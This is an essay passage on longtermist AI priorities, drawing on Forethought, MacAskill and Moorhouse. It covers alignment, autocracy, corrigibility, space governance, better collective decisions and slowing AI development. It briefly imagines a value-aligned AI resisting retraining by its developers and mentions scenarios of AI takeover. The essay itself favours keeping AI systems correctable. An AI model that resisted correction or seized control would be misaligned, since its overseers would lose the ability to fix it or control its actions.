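| Slowing down | High: it keeps options open | Medium: it helps if people use the time well | Mixed: a short pause late on | High: it leaves time for other steps |

**Alignment and preventing autocracy have good support on nearly every view.** Each also depends on the other. Alignment alone could give a dictator a perfectly obedient army, and laws against dictatorship would be worthless if AI systems took control themselves. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse hopes that aiming for a great future and making modest improvements will lead to similar work in practice, and cites concentrated power as bad for both.

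The aims of safety and flourishing conflict most directly over AI character. Forethought distinguishes a *corrigible* AI, which lets people correct it, from a *value-aligned* one, which tries to do good. Suppose a minister asks an AI adviser for a plan to postpone an election indefinitely. A purely corrigible adviser might write it, while a value-aligned one might object. But an AI that is sure of its own values may also object when its developers try to retrain it, even if they are right to do so.

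If survival is the only concern, that favours corrigibility, which means keeping AI systems correctable. MacAskill's scale argument makes good values more important, partly because they might make even an AI takeover less terrible. A system that cared somewhat about humans might leave them the Earth and take resources only from elsewhere. As long as nobody can reliably check an AI's values, it seems wise to keep the system correctable and teach it to refuse a few clearly terrible requests, such as helping with a coup. Giving it broad freedom to act on its own idea of the good would be much harder to undo.

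Space governance has the largest gap between what is at stake and what people can do now. Forethought notes that the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of that energy could dominate the others without a war. One small step would be to add a clause to new space laws that makes any claim beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. Moorhouse, whose colleagues at Forethought are researching space, doesn't think space governance should be the next big cause for effective altruists, and a few specialists are probably enough for now.

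Better collective decisions would help with all the other work. Researchers have recommended better voting methods for decades, but Forethought knows of hardly any major institution that has adopted them. AI tools may be easier to introduce than a new voting system. For instance, an independent agency could rate chatbots on whether they help users reach accurate beliefs, and civil servants could start using the best ones before a crisis.

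People disagree most about slowing down. MacAskill would slow the intelligence explosion to give people time to think, while Bostrom would get to AGI quickly and delay only after that. In January 2026, Amodei wanted limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger, but by September he was publicly calling for a slower pace. How the slowdown happens also matters, because a country or project far enough ahead to stop safely may also be strong enough to rule everyone else. Forethought therefore prefers a lead that several companies or democracies share.

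These priorities are for the field, and one person's skills may matter more to their own choice. An engineer who is good at finding hidden goals in AI systems should probably keep doing that, even if MacAskill's figures are right. The choice is closer for a lawyer who could work on either asteroid rights or military AI contracts. If AGI may be only a year or two away, the contracts should come first, because the army could be using the systems long before anyone reaches another star.
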